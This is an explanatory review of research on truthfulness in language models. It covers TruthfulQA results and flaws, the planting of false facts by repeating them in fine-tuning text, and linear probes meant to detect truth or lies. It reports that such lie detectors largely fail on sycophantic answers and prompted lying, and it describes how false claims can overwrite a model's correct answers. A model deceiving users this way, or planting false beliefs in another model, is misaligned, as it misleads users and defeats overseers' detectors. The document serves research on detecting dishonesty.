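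Larger models did worse. The largest model in the openly available GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. This was partly because small models gave less informative answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. But smaller models also did better on a multiple-choice version, in which models only assigned probabilities to supplied answers.

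Lin and colleagues tested whether the form of the questions had confused the larger models. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. Rewording the original questions made little difference. The GPT-Neo/J result also helps to rule out an effect of the filtering, which used only GPT-3. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the models' answers and not from counts of the false claims in their training text, but it fits Krestnikov's finding that a model follows the majority when the false system is consistent.

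The pattern changed as developers trained models to do more than predict text. *WebGPT* (2021) describes versions of GPT-3 that could search the web and were further trained with human feedback. The percentage of their answers that were both truthful and informative rose with model size. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a new version with two choices per question. It also reports that scores now seem to improve with size even among base models, although these still score well below chat models of similar general ability. The early result therefore does not hold for larger models in general. A model that predicts text better may learn to recognize when an article is about to correct a misconception, as well as when a writer is about to repeat one.

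### Why TruthfulQA has lost force

Rising scores are hard to interpret, partly because the test has been public since 2021. Bang and colleagues describe it as saturated because models have trained on its contents. They also found faults in its official answers. One says that recreational cannabis use is illegal in every Asian country, but Thailand decriminalised the drug for a time after the test came out. When they ran Llama 3.1 405B on one multiple-choice version, more than 200 of the answers marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) reports that a separate check against official sources led to changes in 238 entries.

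A model can also pick out the true answers by their wording. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the benchmark's original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of each other, so the option that differed from the rest was a good guess. The benchmark's creators responded with the two-choice version. They doubted that earlier models had exploited the flaw much, because nearly all of those models scored higher with two choices than with the longer lists, where exploiting it would have helped.

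The new version has a similar weakness. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, including its length, its hedging and its number of negations. It separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy, again without seeing the questions. This is partly because 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones, according to the paper's project page. The classifier's accuracy was higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on one public leaderboard in September 2026. The comparison is loose, since those models had to answer the questions, but it shows that a moderate score need not reflect knowledge.

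A classifier trained on a language model's representations of TruthfulQA answers may detect wording more than truth. Namjoo and colleagues trained such classifiers and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the wording typical of a true one. With representations from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, accuracy was 26.7%, far worse than guessing. It rose to 45.0% when they trained the classifier on a cleaned set of 476 TruthfulQA pairs. On ordinary new questions, accuracy was just above 60% with either training set.

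### Repeating false claims to a trained model

Krestnikov's models were trained on truth and error together from the start. Developers also continue pretraining finished models on newer text to keep them current, and that text may contradict something a model already answers correctly. In *Layer of Truth* (2026, first appeared in 2025), Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka studied what happens when the new text repeats false claims. Synthetic document fine-tuning uses similar repetition to teach a model a chosen claim.

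The researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible false alternative, such as Marseille for the capital of France or "ball" for the rubber object that hockey players hit. They then wrote each claim in many forms, including encyclopedia entries, news stories and forum posts. The models trained on this text for about 12,000 steps. False versions made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the text, and true versions the rest.

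With 10% false text, the models gave the planted answer to 5–9% of questions. The share rose to 27–33% with 50% false text and to more than 55% with 90% or 100%, reaching about 64% in the largest model. (The paper's abstract applies the 55% figure to the whole range from 50% upwards, which does not match its detailed results.) Between a quarter and a third of answers matched neither version, and this proportion changed little as the amount of false text grew, so the planted answers mostly replaced right ones.

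The result at 50% is the closest to Krestnikov's experiments because true and false versions were equally common in the new text. The models still gave the planted answers in only a minority of cases, probably partly because they had already learned the correct answers in their original pretraining. This result does not show a preference for truth, because the correct answers would also have been more common in the original training text.

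A model's answers tended to stay stable over many steps and then flip suddenly. With entirely false text, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. Early in training, models could also produce explanations for the planted answer. One stated that helium, which has two protons, has atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus". Much later, the false answers remained, but the explanations often broke down into repetition. When Churina and colleagues asked the same questions in Russian, correct answers also declined, but more of the wrong answers were unclear instead of matching the planted claim.

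The researchers applied the model's final output step to the activations at each earlier layer to see where the change happened. This gives a rough reading of which answer ranks highest at that layer. In the 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter model, the false answer overtook the true one mainly in layers 25 to 36. After training on false text alone, one model still ranked "cheetah" above "tiger" as the fastest animal through most of its layers, then reversed the order near the end. For some other questions, the false answer was ahead as early as layer 9.

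Churina and colleagues also copied activations from the model before the false training into the same position in the model after it. This restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. They suggest that the false training may have damaged the steps that turn stored knowledge into an answer more than the knowledge itself. The experiment cannot show whether they are right, because the earlier model could still produce the correct answer and the activations copied from it may already contain that answer.

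These models' scores also fell sharply on a test of common sense unrelated to the 52 facts, whereas continued training without false claims caused only a modest decline. Their TruthfulQA scores mostly stayed about the same, so that test would not have revealed the damage. The models were trained only on the chosen facts and their false versions, but a real update would mix a few false claims with a great deal of other text. The experiments show that enough repetition can replace a correct answer in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but not how much repetition it would take in an ordinary update to a much larger model.

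## Probes that separate true statements from false ones

A model that outputs a common error might still represent it internally as false. Since 2022, researchers have used probes to look for such representations, hoping to find a truth direction, which is a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. They have found many, but it is much less clear what these directions represent.

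### Searching for truth without labels

Most probes learn from statements that people have labelled, so they can also learn the labellers' mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that exactly one of "Yes" and "No" is the right answer to a clear yes-or-no question.

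The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both, and the probe converts each set of activations into a probability that the text is true. Call these p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to reduce the sum of two penalties:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller probability towards 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. With both probabilities at 0.5, the losses are 0 and 0.25, for a higher total of 0.25.

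Neither penalty depends on the right answer. A probe that gave 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would have zero loss. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and did the same for "No". The loss also stays the same if p⁺ and p⁻ are swapped, so training cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, so a score cannot fall below 50%.

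Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were not misled, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model's activations still separated right answers from wrong ones when its output had become less reliable.

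GPT-J had the weakest result of the five, at 61.7%, and was the only one that predicts text from left to right, as today's chatbots do. Levinstein and Herrmann then tried the method on LLaMA 30b, another left-to-right model, with pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The loss was low, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the probe gave an average of 0.968 to sentences without a negation and 0.035 to sentences with one. It had learned to detect the word "not", even though the researchers had subtracted the averages.

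Hiding the negation better might fix this fault, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method assumes knowledge is the next most prominent difference between the two texts once the most prominent one is removed, which may not be true. Levinstein and Herrmann add that a probe for "true and commonly believed" can satisfy the same loss.

### What happens when "not" is added

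Probes trained with labels also had trouble with negation. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks on labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, and found that they also worked on a subject left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30b. Probes trained on other subjects classified science statements with 81% to 83% accuracy, depending on the layer.

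They then negated some of the science statements, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Next, they added the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set. The probes had now been trained on every test fact in its plain form and on many other sentences with "not", but accuracy rose only to 53–60%.

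A probe that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time, so a score well below 50% is informative. These probes had learned some property that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

### The difference between two averages

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a simpler probe and simpler statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Let μ⁺ be the average of the activations for the true statements in the training set, and μ⁻ the average for the false ones. The truth direction θ is the difference between them:

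θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probe uses the numbers in θ as its weights. The logistic function σ converts the weighted sum of a new statement's activations x, its score, into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · x)

Suppose that a layer had only two activations. The first tracks whether the statement is true, and the second tracks how closely its two names are associated. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Statement | Truth | Activations | Score, trained on plain statements | Score, trained on all eight |
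|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 3) | 14 | 2 |
| Lima is in Peru | True | (1, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| Paris is in Peru | False | (−1, −3) | −14 | −2 |
| Lima is in France | False | (−1, −1) | −6 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 3) | 10 | −2 |
| Lima is not in Peru | False | (−1, 1) | 2 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Peru | True | (1, −3) | −10 | 2 |
| Lima is not in France | True | (1, −1) | −2 | 2 |

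The true plain statements average (1, 2) and the false ones (−1, −2), so θ = (2, 4). "Paris is in France" scores 2 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 14, which σ converts to almost exactly 1. The probe classifies all four plain statements correctly but gets every negated statement wrong. For example, "Paris is not in France" scores 2 × (−1) + 4 × 3 = 10, because the names are still closely associated, so the probe classifies it as true.

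When the training set contains all eight statements, the associations cancel out. The averages become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which gives θ = (2, 0), and the probe classifies every statement correctly. Marks and Tegmark suggested that a property like close association could cause such a reversal. They found that probes generalised better after training on statements together with their opposites.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) showed that this picture fits several real models, including LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B. In these models, true and false statements separate within a plane, not along a single line. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives a simple way to compute two directions in such a plane. The first step is to take the difference between the true and false means, separately for plain statements, here (2, 4), and for negated statements, here (2, −4). The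 sum of the two differences, (4, 0), points along general truth. Subtracting the negated difference from the plain one gives (0, 8), the direction along which adding "not" reverses the relation to truth.

A classifier based on the plane separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. The conference slides for *Truth is Universal* report 93.8% for detecting models' lies in 52 more realistic scenarios.

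Whether a probe fails on negation also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain facts had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated facts in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. In the middle layers, they ranked the negated statements well. The early layers therefore matched the invented example, and later layers accounted for the "not".

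Whether a probe works on negated statements also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that the weakness Levinstein and Herrmann found lies more in the model than in the probe. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as success. They also tested one topic on Llama-3.1-8B with its trained parameters replaced by random ones. AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned in training.

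### Pushing a false statement towards "true"

In larger models, Marks and Tegmark's probes worked well across very different subjects. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Training on numbers cannot have taught a probe how closely Spanish words are associated with their translations, so the two sets of statements must share some other property.

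Marks and Tegmark also changed the activations to test whether the model uses this property. To find where to make the change, they gave the model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked for a label, TRUE or FALSE. They then copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one position and layer at a time. This had a large effect on the label at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including its full stop), and at the very end of the prompt.

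They then took statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" and added θ to the activations at that place, scaled so that it would carry an average false statement to an average true one. For each statement they recorded the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The effect of the change is

effect = (false statements after the change − false statements before) / (true statements − false statements before)

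Suppose false statements start at −0.6 and true ones at 0.8, and adding θ moves the false ones to 0.5. The effect is the shift of 1.1 divided by the original gap of 1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations made false Spanish statements look true, with an effect of 0.85. Subtracting it made true ones look false, with an effect of 0.97. Logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, found a direction that classified the Spanish statements about as well but had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52. Two probes can therefore be similarly accurate even if only one finds a direction that strongly affects the model's output.

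### Separating truth from likelihood

True statements are often also likely ones. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, it was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish vocabulary. A probe that detected only likelihood would therefore seem to detect truth well on either set of statements.

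Negation helps separate truth from likelihood because it reverses the correlation between them. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. The correlation was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated Spanish vocabulary. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that states no facts and ends in either the most likely word or the 100th most likely. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood are negatively correlated, so likelihood cannot explain the success of probes trained on facts.

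The intervention results are less clear. The direction learned from likely and unlikely words also made the 70-billion-parameter model label false Spanish statements as true, with an effect of 0.68, compared with 0.81 for the direction from cities and their negations. This may be because truth and likelihood almost coincide for Spanish vocabulary, but Marks and Tegmark could not explain the result.

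For a harder test, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used prompts to set truth against three other properties:

- *Likelihood.* The prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them. The model then gives the next wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.
- *Persona belief.* The prompt assigns the model a character who privately holds a false belief, such as Nora, who believes that 7 × 6 = 13. It does not tell the model to express that belief.
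- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

The researchers applied their own probe and a range of earlier ones to Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how well six of these probes ranked true answers above false ones, measured by AUROC.

| Training examples for the probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
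|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated facts | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts, given as chat answers | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompts | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Facts as chat answers, plus forced wrong answers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

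The probe trained on plain and negated facts, which follows the methods of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues, easily passes the likelihood test but fails the compliance test. It ranks the wrong answer in the right brackets above the right answer in the wrong brackets about 93% of the time. This is surprising because none of its training examples involved following an instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training a chat model to be honest may link falsehood with disobedience inside the model. Only one earlier probe scored above 0.5 for compliance, and it scored 0 for persona belief.

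The researchers' own probe, in the last row, was also trained on yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For these questions, the wrong answer followed the instruction and was also the likely one, with more than 99% of the probability shared between "Yes" and "No". Training on such examples removes two of the shortcuts, so the perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are not very surprising, as the researchers say. The probe also did best when models played characters with false beliefs, which is better evidence because its training examples did not include such cases. The researchers expect other confounding properties to remain.

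*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains why a model can still have information about truth despite such failures. If a model follows its instructions in every training example, the true answer and the prescribed answer may be so perfectly correlated that no fitting method can separate them. The probe may then track the prescribed answer, even though another linear probe could still read the truth from the same activations.

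A probe trained to detect whether a model's own answers are correct can often do well using only their length or style. To remove such shortcuts, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was right. They added "True" to half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones, so neither the answer alone nor the added word alone helped the probe.

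The probes were trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on two others. Across three models, AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.74 on HaluEval and between 0.57 and 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects. These probes scored higher than probes trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels in five of six comparisons, although the two kinds of probe also read activations at different words. The scores are above chance (0.5) but too low for a dependable error detector, and the models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters.

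In most cases, small neural networks did better than linear probes, which can use only one direction. In one model, the researchers reduced the 2,304 activations to the 16 directions with the most variation. On the original trivia, the probe then kept 72% of its advantage over guessing, but on PopQA it could no longer be distinguished from guessing. The signal that carried over to obscure subjects seems to have been spread over many more directions.

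### A range from general to specific

Such results could mean that models have separate signals for different kinds of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this with five kinds of statement:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water at sea level
- logical, such as a conclusion that follows from two premises
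- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, such as "I told the jury the correct information"

In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. The same probes did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lying. One was sycophancy, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. The other was lying when prompted to "pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world."

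In this second setting, the user has asked for falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie. A probe trained on these examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary facts. The score would have been near 0 if the probe had learned only literal truth, because the labels were reversed, and near 1 if it had learned only whether a statement meets the user's expectations. The result suggests that it learned a mixture of the two, with literal truth the stronger part.

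When the researchers trained one probe on all the sets together, it did well on every one of them. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on a single set fails to find it. This direction cannot be literal truth, because the labels count a false statement as honest when the user has asked for falsehoods. The probe from von Klinski and colleagues ranks true answers higher even when the instructions demand false ones. Each direction is general across the sets used to fit it, but the two give different results exactly when truth and instructions conflict.

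Comparing directions by their angle can also mislead. An activation in this model has 8,192 numbers, but the data vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by how much the activations vary. Suppose two probes have directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. If the first number's variance is 100 times the second's, the weighted similarity is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83, and the two probes will rank most statements in a similar order. The weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes trained on one set worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. Some earlier reports that truth directions for different tasks are unrelated may be due to the choice of measure.

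To find more specific signals, the researchers removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on one kind of statement at a time. Each probe was accurate on the kind it was trained on and close to chance on the others. The activations therefore contain both general and specific signals, along with some that only a few kinds of truth share.

The specific directions seem to matter more than the general one for what a model answers. Ying and colleagues pushed an 8-billion-parameter Llama along each direction while it compared right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. The specific directions raised the right answer's average log-probability advantage by 0.05, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small. The general direction does poorly by the standard of use that Herrmann and Levinstein set for a belief, because a probe can read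 it but there is no sign that the model relies on it to answer correctly.

Further training also changes how the signals relate to each other. Probes trained on factual and other ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter base model, but only 0.62 in the chat model.

### Statements that are neither true nor false for a model

All the probes described so far place every statement somewhere between "true" and "false". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that this leaves out statements about which a model has no information. They count a statement as true for a model if the support for it in the model's stored knowledge reaches a threshold, false if the support for its negation does, and neither if both fall short.

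Contrast-consistent search penalizes low support for both a statement and its negation. If a model gave each a support of 0.1, the consistency loss would be (0.1 − 0.9)² = 0.64, and training would push the probe to favor one over the other.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject two other common assumptions. One is that human labels match what a model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training text never included the name Bissau has no basis for marking the sentence as false. The other is that the signal for truth is always at the last word or full stop. Their probe instead examines every word and learns which ones matter.

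One study tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Statements in the "neither" class used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes trained only on true and false statements could abstain, but they often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. A probe trained on all three classes was much better at separating the invented statements from the other two classes, and carried over better to new subjects.

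The results support a third signal more strongly than they support the claim that truth and falsehood are not opposites. The evidence for that claim is that the direction separating true statements from all others was far from the reverse of the direction separating false statements from all others. This can happen even if truth and falsehood are exact opposites. For example, if true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and unknown ones at (0, 1), the difference of means between true statements and the rest is (1.5, −0.5), and for false statements it is (−1.5, −0.5). These directions are not opposites because both also point away from the unknown statements.

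The third signal may also have little to do with truth. Every "neither" statement contained an invented name, so the probe could have been detecting unfamiliar words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that they need more natural examples of missing knowledge.

A statement such as "This sentence is false" lacks a truth value for a different reason. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, trained probes on a 4-billion-parameter model to separate coherent statements from contradictions, paradoxes and conceptual puzzles. The probes reached 79% accuracy with both classes weighted equally, compared with 54% for a classifier that used only text length. The study used 85 prompts based on 17 cases, which is too few to show whether this signal is related to the one for invented names.

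### Truth, or agreement with the training text

Likelihood alone cannot explain how the best probes work, since they rank true answers first even when the prompt makes false ones more probable. It still explains some other probes well, such as the one trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, which scored 0.399 on the likelihood test.

A probe might instead detect agreement with the training text as a whole, which is much harder to rule out. "Paris is not in Peru" is improbable, but it agrees with what people have written about Paris. The tests that separate truth from likelihood mostly use sentences like this, or prompts that make a well-known fact temporarily improbable. In both cases, the true answer is still the one the training text supports. Marks and Tegmark accept that their statements cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed".

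The results on fiction also fit this explanation. Probes trained on empirical facts separate true from false statements about Frodo's journey. Frodo never existed, so we would not expect a direction that reflected only facts about the world to separate these statements. The true ones are true within the story, but a model learns what is true within a story only from text.

Some evidence limits this explanation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares falsehoods that people in a past era believed with falsehoods they did not. The direction separating the two groups was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so the truth probe does not simply detect that some people once endorsed a claim. However, modern text usually reports that the old beliefs were wrong, so a probe that tracked agreement with most of the training text would give the same result. The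 paper also acknowledges that its truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

The evidence best supports several partly shared signals. They explain why a probe trained on numbers can classify Spanish vocabulary, why the same kind of probe can fail on sycophancy, and why training on more varied examples helps. A single general direction exists in the weaker sense that researchers can fit one to all their examples, but which one they find depends partly on how they label cases of conflict. To separate truth from agreement with the training text, researchers would need statements that most of the text is wrong about but whose truth a model could work out from the rest. They would also need to know what the text contains, which is easiest with small models trained on text the researchers wrote themselves.

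## How a small transformer learns to mark statements as true

Pretraining text does not label statements as true or false, so next-token prediction must somehow produce the truth signal that Bao and colleagues traced to training. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose one way this could happen and demonstrate it in a network small enough to analyse in full. They generated the training text themselves, so they knew how often each statement appeared and which ones were false.

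### True statements near other true statements

The starting point is the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can give the second a higher probability and so lower its loss.

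As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues used the dataset from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), in which annotators marked whether each event in a text certainly happened, certainly did not happen, or was in doubt. Of the 71,274 mentions with a "certain" label, 2.09% were certainly false. If these were scattered at random, the probability that two mentions from the same article were both false would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. The measured probability was 0.0009, about twice that.

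I don't think these numbers support the hypothesis. Li and colleagues told annotators to judge each event from the text alone, without outside knowledge. In one of their examples, a driver brakes but is "unable to stop in time". The annotators marked the event "stop" as certainly not having happened, although the sentence may be true. So the clustering is of events that did not happen, and an article about a cancelled concert tour would mention several. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the texts as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took them from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, where false claims should be fairly rare. This dataset does not test the hypothesis, which is still plausible because some websites repeat many conspiracy theories and encyclopedias repeat few.

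### What a model gains by tracking truth

Each training example for the small network has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, as in "France Paris Peru Lima". Otherwise, the program draws both at random from the full set of attributes, as in "France Rome Peru Oslo". The first pair therefore shows whether to expect a correct attribute in the second.

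Suppose there are A possible attributes, with A large, and the network has memorised the correct one for every subject. If it ignores the first pair, it does best by giving the second subject's correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spreading the rest evenly over the others. If it uses the first pair, it can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 in true sequences and spread its probability evenly over all attributes in false ones. The table gives the loss on the second attribute in bits (base-2 logarithms).

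| Sequence | How often | Loss, ignoring the first pair | Loss, using the first pair | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | ρ | −log₂ ρ | 0 | −log₂ ρ |
| False | 1 − ρ | log₂ A − log₂(1 − ρ) | log₂ A | −log₂(1 − ρ) |

Weighting each saving by how often it occurs gives the average saving:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This quantity, the binary entropy of ρ, is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it equals 1 bit. At ρ = 0.99 it is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. Roughly four-fifths of that comes from the rare false sequences, where the network stops assigning probability to the correct attribute. Training therefore favors detecting truth partly because it improves predictions on false sequences.

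### How matching terms cancel

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, combines information from earlier tokens in a step called attention. The simplest network that Ravfogel and colleagues studied has one layer, which averages the contributions of all the tokens so far. A normalisation step then divides the activations by their length, so the result always has a length of 1. Each word has two places in the activations, one for the word as input and one for the word as a possible output.

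After training, reading "France" adds to the component for "Paris" as an output and subtracts from the component for "France" as an input. Reading "Paris" subtracts from the first and adds to the second, so the contributions of "France" and "Paris" cancel, while those of "France" and "Rome" do not. In effect, the network compares the attribute it predicted with the one it read.

In symbols, let eₓ stand for reading subject x, and u_y for attribute y as a possible output. The correct attribute of x is g(x), and g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to. The layer's matrix W then gives

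W eₓ = −α₁ eₓ + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

where α₁, α₂, β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. If y is the correct attribute, the sum of the two lines shrinks to (α₂ − α₁) eₓ + (β₁ − β₂) u_y. Its squared length is smaller than that of a mismatched pair by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

This example sets all four constants to 1 and omits the layer's contributions from token positions. Before normalisation, the network's activations at "Peru" have a length of 1.25 after a true pair and 1.41 after a false pair. Dividing by these lengths gives the following output scores.

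| Possible output | After "France Paris Peru" | After "France Rome Peru" |
|---|---|---|
| Lima | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Paris | 0 | 0.24 |
| Rome | 0 | −0.24 |
| Any other capital | 0 | 0 |

The network multiplies the scores by a constant and converts them to probabilities. After the true pair, "Lima" has the highest score by a clear margin. After the false pair, its score is lower because the longer vector shrinks more, and it ties with "Paris", the attribute that the network predicted earlier but that did not appear. The network therefore gives a memorised attribute a higher probability when the text has been correct so far.

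Normalisation also allows a linear probe to detect truth in this network. Before that step, the layer adds up each word's contribution, so the activations for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" have the same total as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". No weighted sum of the activations can therefore score both true pairs above a cut-off and both false pairs below it. Normalisation rescales every number by an amount that depends on whether the pair matches. In the example, the marker for the third position equals 1 in every sequence before normalisation. Afterwards it is 0.80 if the first pair was true and 0.71 if it was false, so a probe can distinguish the two cases.

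### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained a version with every part adjustable, including attention and the representation of each word. The data had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the sequences were true. The network memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, and at this stage it gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1 even in false sequences. A probe began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. The change was abrupt, and at about the same time the network lowered the probability of the correct attribute in false sequences.

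One possible reason for the delay is that memorising an attribute can save up to 9 bits (log₂ 512) each time it appears, while tracking truth saves an average of 0.08 bits per sequence. The network also has nothing to compare an attribute with until it has memorised the correct one. The delay grew as false sequences became rarer, but the separation still appeared when only one sequence in 1,000 was false. With no false sequences, the attention step learned to ignore the first pair and the separation never appeared. Ravfogel and colleagues do not have a theory that predicts the timing.

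The same order appeared in small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as which language a person speaks. The sentences in each pair were either both true or both false. Each network learned only one type of fact, so the experiment cannot explain why a truth direction found with statements about numbers also works for Spanish vocabulary, as Marks and Tegmark reported for larger models.

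### Evidence from pretrained models

If the hypothesis also describes large models, false sentences early in a prompt should make a correct answer less likely later. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B with CounterFact sentences about the languages people speak. The probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of 4.55 when two false sentences came first instead of two true ones. Adding a multiple of the difference-of-means truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences.

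The first result fits the hypothesis, but it would also appear if the model had only learned a pattern of naming the wrong language. The test does not include false sentences on a different subject, which could help tell the two explanations apart.

The researchers also looked for the two phases in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released copies saved during pretraining. The model completed a factual statement that came after either true or false statements. The table shows how often it ranked the correct token first, how much more uncertain its predictions were after false statements (measured by entropy), and how accurately a probe classified the earlier statements as true or false.

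| Training step | Correct token ranked first | Extra uncertainty after false statements | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.759 |
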